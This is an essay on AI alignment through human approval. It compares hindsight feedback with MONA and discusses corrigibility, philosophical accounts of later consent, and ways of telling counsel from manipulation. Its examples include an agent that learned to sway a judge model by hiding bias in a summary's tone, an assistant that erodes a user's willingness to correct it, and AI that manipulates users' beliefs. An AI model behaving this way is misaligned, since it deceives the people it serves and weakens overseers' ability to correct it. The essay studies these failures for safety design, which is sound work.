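Hindsight training and MONA address opposite weaknesses in human judgement. Liang and colleagues let the judge see what happened because people's forecasts are easy to inflate, and in their shopping study this produced chatbots that served customers better. Farquhar and colleagues withhold the outcome because an agent may have tampered with it, or with the judge, before the judge decides.

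The television that can't play 3D films is a hard case for MONA, because the lie takes only one step and a customer will approve if they believe it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback addresses this kind of failure, but they would rather use advance approval and find other ways to help the overseer see through misleading answers.

Their main evidence for this preference comes from a variation on the loan task. They kept the short-sighted training but based approval on a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the language model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and its score became the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone swayed the fixed model. So training an agent one step at a time isn't enough if the approval for each step depends on what happens after it.

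This is good evidence that judging in hindsight can reward a hidden scheme. It doesn't show that this always happens, because the researchers had made the outcome score reward the wrong decisions. In the shopping study, the outcome was whether the customer got the product they needed, and nothing said about the product could change its features. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the judge can foresee the consequences and whether experiencing them would distort their judgement.

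| Case | Can the judge foresee the result? | Could the result change the judge's standards? | Safer time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a television with a hidden defect | No | Hardly | Afterwards |
| Soothing Alice for a year | Yes, if someone describes it honestly | Yes | Beforehand |
| Making a copy of Ruth's father | No | Yes | Neither is reliable |

Ruth's case is the best reason to want hindsight, but it is also a strong reason to distrust it. Advance approval would at least let her refuse while she is unsure, though she might miss out on something she would have valued.

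A judge who never sees an outcome may still be influenced by predicting it. In his conversation with Lindner, Filan imagined an AI that makes chemicals, one of which leaves its overseer pleasantly woozy. The overseer predicts that he will approve later, takes this as a good sign and approves now. Filan pointed out that an overseer who doesn't foresee his later approval has no such reason to reward the chemical, and one who understands that the chemical would cause his approval will refuse. The danger arises when the overseer foresees his approval but not its cause. The same problem can arise for someone who knows only that Alice will be content in a year, or for a prediction market on her contentment. Lindner thought individuals would rarely have such partial foresight, but agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way.

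Experience similarly lets hindsight influence approval given in advance. People forecast largely from what has worked before, so if soothing Alice last month left her cheerful, an overseer who has learned from that month may approve more soothing.

### Clickbait and the limits of a short horizon

MONA protects against schemes that need several steps, but some harmful influence pays off at once. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with their example of clickbait and disillusioned readers. The following figures are invented, and in them the loss of trust is permanent:

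| What the system shows | Value to a trusting reader | Value to a disillusioned reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 5 | 1 |
| Clickbait | 8 | 2 |

A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because it scores 8 and ordinary news scores 5. The reader then loses trust, and the scores fall to 2 for clickbait and 1 for ordinary news, so the system keeps showing clickbait. Over ten steps the reader gets 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, compared with 50 from showing only ordinary news.

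A system that looks two steps ahead would start with news, because news followed by clickbait is worth 13, while clickbait followed by more clickbait is worth 10. If the system makes a new two-step plan each time, it always postpones the clickbait and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They had also shown that a longer horizon gives a system time to make up for what it loses by changing someone, as with Bob. A short horizon also prevents a system from learning forms of influence that take more steps than its training covers. But it hides delayed harm, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

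MONA's approval term could account for the harm that a short-sighted recommender misses. An editor who expected clickbait to destroy readers' trust could take 4 points off clickbait's score, leaving it at 4, below the 5 for news. An editor who had never seen readers lose trust might take nothing off. MONA would then do no better than a short-sighted recommender until the editor had seen some results.

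The length of a step matters too. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a step were a whole evening of conversation, Alice's assistant could do a good deal of persuading within it. A single message allows less persuasion, but each reassuring message may look kind when judged alone, so MONA could still train the assistant to soothe her.

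### Correction as the fallback

Any overseer will approve some bad actions, so the scheme also needs a way to undo them. Corrigibility is meant to provide this, because a corrigible AI doesn't resist correction or talk people out of it.

A corrigible AI handles the choice between earlier and later judgements in a practical way, by letting the person change its instructions at any time. When Alice tells her assistant to forget the diet and order a burger, a corrigible assistant may remind her of what she said before, but it doesn't resist her or try to change her into someone who will be pleased with it. Proponents hope that an AI with somewhat mistaken aims will do limited harm if people can keep adjusting those aims.

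An approval-directed agent could be corrigible without a separate rule. If Hugh would rate accepting a shutdown highly, Arthur accepts it. Christiano also suggests that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should approve of Arthur consulting him even when it already knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

Correction works only if people notice that something is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues add that people must also be able to design a repair, switch the system off and replace it, all before the system does serious damage. Corrigibility helps only with switching off and replacing the system, so it doesn't help the customer who never finds out about the cheaper dishwasher.

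Some actions also look easier to undo than they are. Ruth might agree to have a copy of her father made because she expects to be able to delete it. But if the copy turns out to be someone who can suffer or who wants to go on living, deleting it won't restore the earlier situation. Ruth wanted a reversible step because her values were unsettled, and whether the step is reversible can depend on those same values.

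A person must also still want to make the correction. Suppose Alice would step in if her assistant ordered more than two fast-food meals a week. It orders two, and after a month she is used to them and would accept three. If her limit rises by one each month and the orders follow, she is eating eight a week after six months. She approved every order beforehand, and the off switch worked throughout. The assistant didn't have to resist correction, because Alice no longer wanted to correct it. An AI that planned this would have defeated the safeguard, and one that only followed her ratings could produce the same result by accident.

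Someone the assistant hasn't influenced could review its work. Alice might ask her doctor to look at a monthly summary, or have the assistant show her the limit she set at the start whenever an order would exceed it. But the doctor has no right to decide what Alice eats, and if she is content, she can ignore the doctor's advice. If she gave the doctor authority at the start to overrule her, the arrangement would have the same risk of lock-in as a prospective specification.

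Forbidding the assistant instead to do anything that makes Alice less likely to correct it would rule out too much. Suppose she is about to cancel a medical appointment because she thinks the assistant booked it by mistake. The assistant should tell her that her doctor asked for the appointment. She will then probably keep it, so the rule would forbid the assistant to tell her something she needs to know, because doing so makes a correction less likely.

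## Whether approval after a change of mind justifies the change

After six months of growing fast-food orders, Alice no longer wants to correct her assistant, and she may sincerely say she is glad things went this way. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether gladness like hers can justify what led to it. Most write about people choosing for themselves, or about parents and governments choosing for others.

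Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening on which she could either work on a paper or go to the cinema. Her reasoning ran:

1. If I stay in and work, tomorrow I'll be glad of it.
2. So I should stay in and work.

Harman uses "gladness" to mean preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened. This preference need not feel pleasant. The reasoning seems sound, and people also use it for larger decisions, such as choosing between a well-paid job and one that leaves time for their family.

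But the same two steps can support choices that look like mistakes. For example, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would be a better-prepared mother later, and that having a baby now would make a good education much harder to get. She also knows that she would love the child and would never wish the child away. If she conceives now, she will be glad she did, so by the same reasoning she should conceive now.

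Future gladness is sometimes a poor guide for obvious reasons. A drug might distort someone's perceptions so that they enjoy ruining their life, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a wasted expedition had led to a great discovery. The girl's gladness would have neither fault, because it would be a reasonable response to a child she really had. The mistake in her argument must therefore lie elsewhere.

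### A preference that is reasonable only later

Harman proposes that the reasoning relies on a hidden premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. The premise is that if you reasonably expect to have some reasonable preference in the future, and expect to be at least as well informed and as good a judge by then, you should have that preference now.

A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal. If you knew that better evidence would convince you tomorrow that a bridge was unsafe, you would have good reason to believe it today. Harman suggests that the principle may hold for beliefs because they always aim at the truth, which is the same whoever is judging. Preferences differ because they can reasonably depend on whom a person loves. Ten years later, the mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer the life with her child in it. At fourteen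 she has no such child to love, so she doesn't yet have what would make that preference reasonable. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would then love a different child. The two steps therefore imply both that she should conceive now and that she should wait. She could avoid the contradiction by concluding only that either choice is reasonable. Harman rejects this as well, because the girl's life would go much better if she waited.

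Picking the option that would leave a person most glad does not help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely enough money to support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child intensely, whereas she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent. An AI that maximised the strength of Mary's later approval would encourage her to have the fifth child.

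Harman makes a parallel argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. This example is more controversial because she uses it to argue that a reasonable later preference can favour a worse outcome, and many deaf people would deny that the outcome is worse. The case of the fourteen-year-old alone is enough to refute Reflection for Desires.

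### The child Deborah would come to love

Pettigrew disputes Harman's account of disability but agrees with her about a woman called Deborah, who has decided to have a baby. Deborah has a virus that will clear within three months. If she conceives before then, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will not face that risk. She now strongly prefers to wait. If she conceived now, she would come to value that particular child above any other she might have had, including the healthy one.

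Pettigrew gives no figures for her choice, but these fit his description:

| Whose standards | Conceive now | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah today | 2 | 10 |
| Deborah later, if she conceived now | 10 | 5 |
| Deborah later, if she waited | 5 | 10 |

When Deborah reasons that she will be glad to have conceived now, she is comparing the 10 and the 5 in the second row. Pettigrew thinks she should instead compare how much she would value each life by the standards she would have while living it, which gives 10 either way. Her present standards then break the tie in favour of waiting, by 10 to 2.

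A choice between two menus shows why he thinks the comparison is wrong. The first menu offers lemon sorbet for dessert, with a pill that makes the diner love sorbet but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream, with a pill that makes the diner hate both desserts but hate chocolate slightly less. The diner will be glad to have chocolate instead of sorbet after choosing the second menu, and will wish for chocolate after choosing the first. The first menu is still better, because the diner enjoys the meal.

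Pettigrew concludes that reasoning from future gladness is always deeply mistaken, even when the question is whether to go for a run. Harman thinks it is usually good reasoning, because people are usually glad of a choice when it was the better one. They disagree less than it seems, since Harman accepts Pettigrew's point that gladness afterwards doesn't make a choice right. Gladness can still be a good sign that a choice is right, even if it doesn't belong in the calculation. One run hardly changes what a person values, so tomorrow's gladness is likely to match the judgement they would make today with the same facts. Deborah's gladness is a poor sign because having the child would change whom she loves.

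### Why the vampires' recommendation is weak evidence

Experiences other than coming to love a particular child can also change a person's standards. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would give you great strength and new kinds of sensation, but you would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. Your friends, whose lives and interests were much like yours, have all done it. They say they love it, and that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

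Paul argues that you can't use the usual method, imagining each life and choosing the one you would value more, to decide whether to become a vampire. You can't learn from other people's reports how you would value that life, just as you can't learn from them how you would value the taste of durian. Even with a perfect description, you would still have to decide whether to judge the new life by your present standards or by the ones you would have as a vampire.

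A simpler reason to distrust a unanimous recommendation is that testimony supports a choice only to the extent that people would be less likely to give it if the choice were bad. If diners recommend a good restaurant 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, one recommendation triples the odds that a restaurant is good, and three independent ones multiply them by 27. But if the bite makes people approve of being vampires whether or not it has been good for them, your friends would recommend it in either case, and no number of recommendations would change the odds that it is good for you.

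Your vampire friends can still answer factual questions, such as whether the bite hurts. Doubting their approval also gives you no reason to trust human opinion instead. People who recoil from drinking blood are judging by standards that come with their own lives too, and they might recoil even if vampires lived better.

Paul proposes asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson (2017) object to the weight she gives to how an outcome feels. For example, someone who believes it is wrong to live on other people's blood has a reason to refuse that life without knowing how much they would enjoy it.

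### The nobleman's promise

A person who expects to change can also try to deny the changed self any say. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man asking for her consent as someone else.

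In middle age, he does ask his wife to break the promise she made him when he was young. She may feel that she owes the promise to the young man, and that the older man can't release her from it. If a person's later judgement always overrode the earlier one, she would have no reason to hesitate.

People who side with the nobleman's wife probably do so largely because they sympathise with his ideals. If a young landowner wanted to keep every acre, feared that age would make him generous, and extracted the same promise from his wife, few people would want her to hold him to it, even though the two cases have the same structure. The nobleman's case therefore shows that a person can have good reason to bind a later self, but not that the earlier self is always right.

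Pettigrew discusses a modern version of the nobleman's case. Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit it, because Pettigrew's weighted average gives less weight to the preferences of a retired self with such different values.

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because the Sirens' song will enchant him. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore him even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. Alice made a similar request when she told her assistant to refuse if she later asked for unhealthy food. Whether the assistant should still refuse after she changes her mind depends partly on what kind of change she expected.

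Odysseus will presumably want to sail on once he can no longer hear the song. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives a more everyday example of temptation. At one o'clock, someone wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once logged on, they want thirty, and at half past one they wish they had stopped after five. An app that cuts them off after five minutes serves the preference they had before logging on and the one they have afterwards. The nobleman's change of heart lasts, so he never comes to agree with his earlier self again.

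If Alice craves burgers at ten at night and is grateful at breakfast that her assistant refused her, the assistant is in the position of Odysseus's crew. If she has asked every morning for three months to have burgers again, it is closer to the position of the nobleman's wife, but has a weaker case for refusing because nobody else would benefit from Alice's diet as the peasants would from the land. The assistant could agree at the start to lift the ban only if she asks on several mornings in a row. This would block a passing craving but allow a lasting change of mind. Someone who feared a lasting change, as the nobleman did, would reject the arrangement. It would also fail if the assistant had caused the change itself.

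A firmer rule would treat every such instruction as final. Pettigrew objects that a person could then make a plan for their whole life and never be free to act on a new preference. The philosopher Eric Chwang raises a harder case in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009). Someone leaves clear instructions for euthanasia if they ever become mildly senile, but when that happens, they want to live. Even though they foresaw exactly this situation, it is hard to believe the earlier instruction gives anyone permission to kill them.

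### Consent that comes afterwards

Odysseus consented before anyone restrained him, but paternalism, interfering with people's liberty for their own good, usually lacks such consent. Dworkin describes parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see the restrictions as wise, and he calls this an appeal to future-oriented consent. He presents it as a limit on parents' power, not as permission to do whatever a child can learn to like. For adults, he appeals instead to restrictions that fully rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own weaknesses.

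Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gives actual consent a larger role and bases on it a condition she considers both necessary and sufficient for justifying paternalism. On her account, as Van De Veer (1979) explains in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, the consent may come before or after the intervention. Carter also counts people who have said nothing but are disposed to consent when asked or when they learn some relevant fact.

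Brainwashing is the obvious difficulty, because it can produce both the consent and the disposition. John Rawls had already warned in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that paternalism doesn't permit attacks on people's convictions and character merely because they would consent later. Carter's account includes a further condition that bears on such cases. A version that rules them out would run:

1. After the intervention, the person consents, or would consent if asked or if they learned some relevant fact.
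2. The intervention did not produce that consent, or the disposition to give it, by an illegitimate route.

Whether this is circular depends on what "illegitimate" means. If it means a route that the person would not approve of afterwards, the condition is circular, and a successful brainwasher passes it. Dropping the word removes the circularity, but the condition then rules out any consent that the intervention produced, which excludes nearly all upbringing and teaching. Omar's tutor could never appeal to Omar's later enjoyment of mathematics. The condition could instead exclude routes that the person would have rejected beforehand. But as Chwang points out, children who grow up in a cult never held an earlier view from which they could have rejected it, and neither did children who receive a good education.

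The remaining option is to explain legitimacy without mentioning approval. Chwang suggests that brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's own reasoning. By contrast, a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still decide for himself whether he minds. Chwang leaves a full account of which routes are legitimate to others. This avoids the circle but makes later approval less important, because that account, rather than approval, has to separate education from brainwashing. Whether anyone can give such an account is the same question as whether anyone can tell counsel from manipulation.

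Chwang also argues that consent differs from gratitude. In an example he takes from Van De Veer, thugs knock you out and you miss a plane that later explodes. You may be glad they did it and still want to take them to court. For Chwang, consenting to something afterwards means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. The endorsement that a retrospective specification rewards is closer to gratitude than to consent. Alice could approve of how her year turned out and still hold that the assistant had no right to steer her.

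Chwang argues that most objections to later consent apply equally to consent given beforehand. People change their minds before an operation as well as after it, and a brainwasher can produce prior consent too. The hardest case for him is a man who has sex with a woman against her will, correctly expecting that she will consent afterwards. Chwang is willing to grant that this is still rape, and he explains why by saying that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at any other time. This accounts for the case but leaves open why a refusal at the time should have such force only for sex. Someone who refuses medical treatment, or who refuses to let an assistant reshape their convictions, could reasonably claim the same protection.

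Later consent may not be necessary either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a rescuer who stops someone from crossing the unsafe bridge and then finds the person objects. The objection makes it wrong to interfere again, but the first interference remains justified if the rescuer didn't know the person would object.

### Replacing desires with ones that are easier to satisfy

Someone could accept that later approval doesn't justify changing a person and still think the change is good for them. Richard Arneson (2006) imagines that he is married to Sam, devoted to particular friends and relatives, and passionate about philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these attachments and make him desire only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. His life would then contain more satisfaction overall.

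Suppose his present desires would bring him 70 points of satisfaction over his lifetime and the new ones would bring 90. If more satisfied desire always makes a life better, the pill benefits him by 20 points. On a rival view, satisfying the desires people already have is good for them, but creating new desires and satisfying those adds nothing. On that view, the 90 points give him no reason to take the pill, and he has a reason not to, because he would abandon Sam and everything else he cares about.

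Another example from Parfit makes the first view hard to accept. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The drug brings neither pleasure nor pain, and you will never run out of it, so you satisfy each desire at once. You would rather not have become an addict, but this wish is weaker than all your morning desires combined. If the total amount of satisfied desire is what matters, the person who made you an addict made you better off.

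The rival view also has to explain why people often seem to benefit from new desires, as children do when they discover an interest, and why someone tormented by a hopeless love may be better off without it. Defenders of the view can answer that these changes serve desires the person has anyway, such as the child's wish not to be bored or the lover's wish to stop suffering. But they still have to say which desires count. Suppose Arneson is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet. If the desires that count are the ones he will have if nobody intervenes, they include those the pill will give him, and a friend who knows what it does might have no reason to knock it out of his hand.

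The dispute matters for Alice because her satisfaction was real. On the first view, the assistant that soothed her may have made her life better, at least if her health held up. On the second, it failed her unless the soothing also served something she already wanted, such as relief from constant worry. Her approval isn't evidence for one view over the other, because we would expect it on both.

### How the approval came about

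Harman concludes that future gladness is a reason to believe a choice is right, but that other facts can defeat this reason. Her partial list of such facts includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, gladness that comes from attachment to someone, and gladness that comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last fits the vampires, and it may fit Alice after a move that left her without her friends or her politics.

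Suppose Alice spends a year on a cookery course and says at the end that it was good for her. If she would say so 90% of the time after a good course and 30% of the time after a bad one, her approval triples the odds that the course did her good. Suppose instead that she spends the year being soothed, and would approve 90% of the time if it was good for her and 85% of the time if it wasn't. Her approval then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, even though she might express it in the same words.

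Harman adds that people who don't know about a defeating fact may reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Alice may not realise how a year of reassurance has changed her, in which case she could sensibly treat her gladness as a sign that the year went well. An assistant that knew how it had caused that gladness would not have the same excuse.

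## Whether counsel can be told apart from manipulation

An assistant that knows how it made Alice glad could hold itself to a standard, but only if someone can state which ways of making a person glad are acceptable. Counsel is acceptable influence on beliefs or desires, such as giving true and relevant information. Manipulation is influence whose method is objectionable, whatever the person thinks afterwards. A designer needs a way to tell the two apart that an AI can apply.

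Most rules that combine present and later judgements don't distinguish counsel from manipulation, so they block good influence. Giving every reachable self a veto protects Bob from conspiracy content but also leaves Diana on the couch and Omar without a tutor. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between having the AI act only where its help is unambiguously good, which favours doing nothing, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, at the risk of deciding badly.

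### One structure, two stories

Nudging Diana to exercise has the same mathematical structure as showing Bob conspiracy content, so an AI that relies on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues argue that a more sophisticated general-purpose objective would not help. If the right behaviour is to nudge Diana but not to influence Bob, any objective that uses only the structure will prescribe the wrong behaviour in at least one of the two cases.

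Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that this is the right behaviour. Someone who would leave Diana in peace can reject the assumption, but would then have to say the same of every welcome influence that shares the structure of Bob's case, including some teaching.

A better objection is that the description leaves something out, because whatever makes us treat the two stories differently should appear in the scores. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to get people to express everything relevant as scores. Designers can write a separate objective for each story once they know which is which, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and nobody can write an objective for every case.

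The argument doesn't show that counsel and manipulation are the same, only that the difference lies outside the scores.

### Walter and the tonic

Surgeons removed a tumour from Walter's wife two weeks before she first drank his herbal tonic. Walter believes the tonic cured her cancer. He brewed it for her every morning and is prouder of this than of anything else he has done. He now asks his AI assistant to help him write a leaflet urging other patients to take the tonic.

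The assistant could show him the dates in the hospital records and answer his questions. Or it could wait until he is alone at night and tell him, week after week, about people who trusted tonics and died, until he can't bear to think about tonics. Suppose everything it tells him is true either way, and he ends up with the same correct belief and is glad of it. Most people would call the first method counsel and the second manipulation. The case is plausible, since conversations with an AI have weakened conspiracy beliefs in an experiment.

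### A distinction built on a mistake

Steven Byrnes makes the pessimistic case in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, arguing that people distinguish counsel from manipulation using a false picture of the mind.

People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, such as when they think a dirty nappy is disgusting in itself. In the same way, when a person or an animal surprises them, they take the unpredictability to be part of its nature. If its surprising movements keep leading to the same result, they conclude that it wants that result. For example, someone watching a friend drink coffee can predict that the cup will reach the friend's mouth, though not each movement of the hand. People see themselves this way too, and so come to believe in an inner self whose wants have no earlier cause.

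On this view of the mind, an action belongs to the person whose will started the chain of causes leading to it. If someone lies to Walter about what a button does and he presses it, the chain seems to start with the liar, who used Walter as an instrument. But every want has causes, and as an observer gets better at predicting someone, less room remains for an uncaused self. Walter's faith in the tonic may have come from a neighbour's recommendation and a month of fear. Byrnes observes that people can feel slightly like puppets when they learn that a hormone from an empty stomach makes them want food.

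Byrnes expects advanced AI to have accurate concepts, and therefore little use for one that depends on this mistake. An AI that could predict how every sentence would affect Walter might regard the hospital records and the frightening stories as just two inputs with known results.

People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't, which is why the title of the bestseller *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". An AI that wanted both to push people in some direction and to avoid manipulating them could tell itself that it was giving helpful counsel.

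Some people who replied to Byrnes think he discards too much. One pointed out that control theory has a notion close to wanting that involves no uncaused will: a thermostat controls a room's temperature by reducing the gap between the actual and the set temperature. Another gave a similarly plain definition of deception: one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably create false beliefs, and the other then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. Byrnes agrees that precise notions can overlap with the everyday one. This definition of deception covers much manipulation, but it wouldn't cover the night-time stories, because Walter's belief at the end is correct.

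In a different reply, a commenter gave a reason to think that a precise notion exists, though nobody has found it. A general intelligence presumably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one problem could overwrite the goals of the others, nothing would get done, so capable minds must already contain some form of non-manipulation between their parts. The commenter conceded that this argument doesn't show what the notion would be. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. He thinks someone drying a sweater for a party avoids shrinking it in a hot dryer because the wish to look nice stays at the back of their mind throughout.

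### An adviser with no stake in the answer

One substitute for the everyday distinction between counsel and manipulation is based on the AI's aim. The AI should give people relevant information without trying to make them want anything in particular. The information may change their desires, but the AI hasn't chosen it to change them in a given direction.

This separates Walter's two conversations well. The assistant that frightens him keeps doing so until he gives up the tonic, so what it does next depends on what he concludes. The other would have shown him the records even if they had supported the tonic.

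Byrnes thinks the proposal has many merits, but rejects it because explaining something unfamiliar requires caring what the listener ends up believing. Suppose the records date the operation 3/4, and Walter takes this to mean 3 April when it means 4 March. An assistant that didn't care what he believed would have no reason to correct him. Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, particularly about AI safety, and explain them to people. He wants it to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a better explanation. Such an AI would be trying to change people's beliefs, which often changes their desires too.

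One reply keeps most of Byrnes's proposal but has the AI try to make sure that people fully understand the evidence, without trying to affect the conclusion they draw from it. The assistant would then correct Walter's reading of the date, check that he had followed the argument, and stop, even if he still credited the tonic. This seems the most useful amendment that anyone offered Byrnes, but it depends on the assistant being able to tell misunderstanding from disagreement. If it treated Walter's continued faith in the tonic as proof that he hadn't understood, it would again be trying to affect his conclusion.

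A second reply would let an AI influence people's beliefs on the questions they ask it, but not choose its answers to affect what they do. If it was worried about the consequences, it could say so openly instead of slanting the discussion. Walter's assistant could tell him that it was raising the records because other patients might read his leaflet. This seems sensible where the AI is right. But as another commenter observed, someone sincerely explaining a false religion or conspiracy theory may behave exactly like the nerd, and may be unable to tell that their own case is different. That commenter would also consider how much the listener wants to hear and how much is at stake.

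An AI with no stake in the answer can still influence someone without trying to, because it must choose its words. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. An assistant describing an operation that 90% of patients survive could give both rates, but it would still have to put one first.

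### Clever in pursuit of someone else's goal

Another substitute is an attempt to define a free agent precisely. Abram Demski, following Yudkowsky, suggests that someone is an agent, from an observer's point of view, if the observer can predict the results of their actions better than the actions themselves. A novice can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Demski calls this Vingean agency.

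This view makes agency relative to what an observer can work out, but that needn't make agency unreal. Temperature is useful to anyone who can't track every particle in a gas, even though an all-knowing observer wouldn't need it. An AI might then respect people by preserving their agency in this sense.

Byrnes replies that this would permit brainwashing. If an AI made someone want as many paperclips as possible, and that person pursued the goal with plans too clever to predict, they would still be a Vingean agent. The definition concerns how people pursue their goals, so it doesn't rule out manipulation that changes the goals themselves. If Walter had been frightened out of his belief, he could still campaign against tonics as inventively as he once promoted them.

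A reply to Byrnes adds a condition about trust, taken from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. His reflection principle holds that a person's present beliefs should defer to their expected future ones:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x.

Here P₀(A) is the probability the person gives to claim A now, and P₁(A) is the probability they will give it later. If Walter learned only that he would be 90% sure tomorrow that surgery had cured his wife, he should be 90% sure of it today. The principle has obvious exceptions, since people expect to forget what they had for lunch and don't trust the opinions they will have when drunk. The reply calls a way of changing one's mind legitimate if it follows the principle, but admits that this is mostly a convenient name and leaves open what makes a change legitimate.

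It does give the assistant a question to ask. If reading the records would lead Walter to credit the surgeons, would he now take that as a sign that they deserve the credit? He probably would, and he probably wouldn't say the same about a conclusion he reached through weeks of fear. But people who cherish a belief often have reasons to distrust whatever might correct it, and if Walter thinks that hospitals falsify their records, he may reject both conclusions.

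Harman's fourteen-year-old is already a counterexample to such a principle when it is applied to desires. Another possible test for desires is whether people regard a change as legitimate beforehand. That test explains why people refuse heroin they know they would enjoy, and it would also allow Omar to refuse his tutor.

### A part in one's own change

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good.

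Three people come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely to jazz until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos a recommender system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so judging the taste itself can't explain why Elsa's change seems wrong and Daniel's doesn't.

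Ammann explains that Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A change is illegitimate to the extent that the process takes away or seriously impairs this ability. Finley's case falls in between because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the system may have exploited habits that are hard to resist.

*4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes how an assistant could manipulate its user without malice. An assistant can get better at guessing what its user wants either by understanding the user better or by making the user more predictable. If someone is equally likely to choose any of five dinners, the assistant's best guess is right 20% of the time. If it gradually gets them to order nothing but a burger and fries, it can guess correctly every time.

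A researcher who replied to the essay disputed that AI systems generally make people more predictable. Most recommenders choose whatever is most likely to get the next click, and clickbait can make a reader's later behaviour harder to predict. A system might even gain from making a user fickle, if it could easily please the user in every mood. The researcher's more important point for Ammann's account was that a completely benevolent company would have the same problem, because it wouldn't know how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann largely agreed and attributed some of the pressure towards predictability to the economic setting in which companies use these systems.

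Ammann's account treats inaction more fairly than a rule that compares everything with an inaction baseline, because it also counts keeping a user from discovering new values as a harm. An assistant may do this by suggesting only hobbies that suit the user's present values.

The assistant that frightens Walter fails the test because he doesn't know what it is doing and so can't stop it. Showing him the records does better, since he can question them or close the file. But unlike Daniel, Walter never suspected that he was wrong, and he would rather keep his belief. And once he has seen the dates, he can't unsee them.

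One critic of the account suggested that some such changes may be acceptable even though nobody can correct their course once they have begun, and compared them to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann saw the appeal of this but preferred missing some good changes to risking much worse ones, and would not press a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful. As a practical compromise, the assistant could tell Walter that the records bear on his leaflet and ask whether he wants to see them, so that he at least decides whether to start such a change.

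### Departure from careful thought

Paul Christiano suggests comparing a message's effect with idealized deliberation, the process by which someone would think a question through under good conditions. A message is more suspect the further it moves the person from that process.

Christiano developed the idea for a case in which an outsider uses AI to persuade someone whose own AI is trying to protect them. If a tonic company sends Walter a message to change his conclusion, his AI can see what he concludes and take into account how the message works when estimating what he would conclude after idealized deliberation. If his AI knows everything the company knows, the company can't expect to push that estimate in a predictable direction. An opinion that the message reliably produces is poor evidence of what Walter would think after such deliberation.

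This protects the AI's estimate more than it protects Walter, who may still believe the company. But his AI could warn him or filter the message. Christiano thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker might write several natural-sounding messages and send the most persuasive, but an equally skilled defender can predict the same likely effects.

Suppose an ordinary message about the tonic is equally likely to move Walter towards it or away from it. The company's AI drafts three messages each time and sends one that moves him towards the tonic if any of them would. At least one will seven times in eight, so on average 17 or 18 of every 20 messages sent will favour the tonic. An honest correspondent would reach 17 or more in only about one in 780 sets of 20. Each message looks innocent on its own, but a defender who counts how many favour the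 tonic will notice the pattern.

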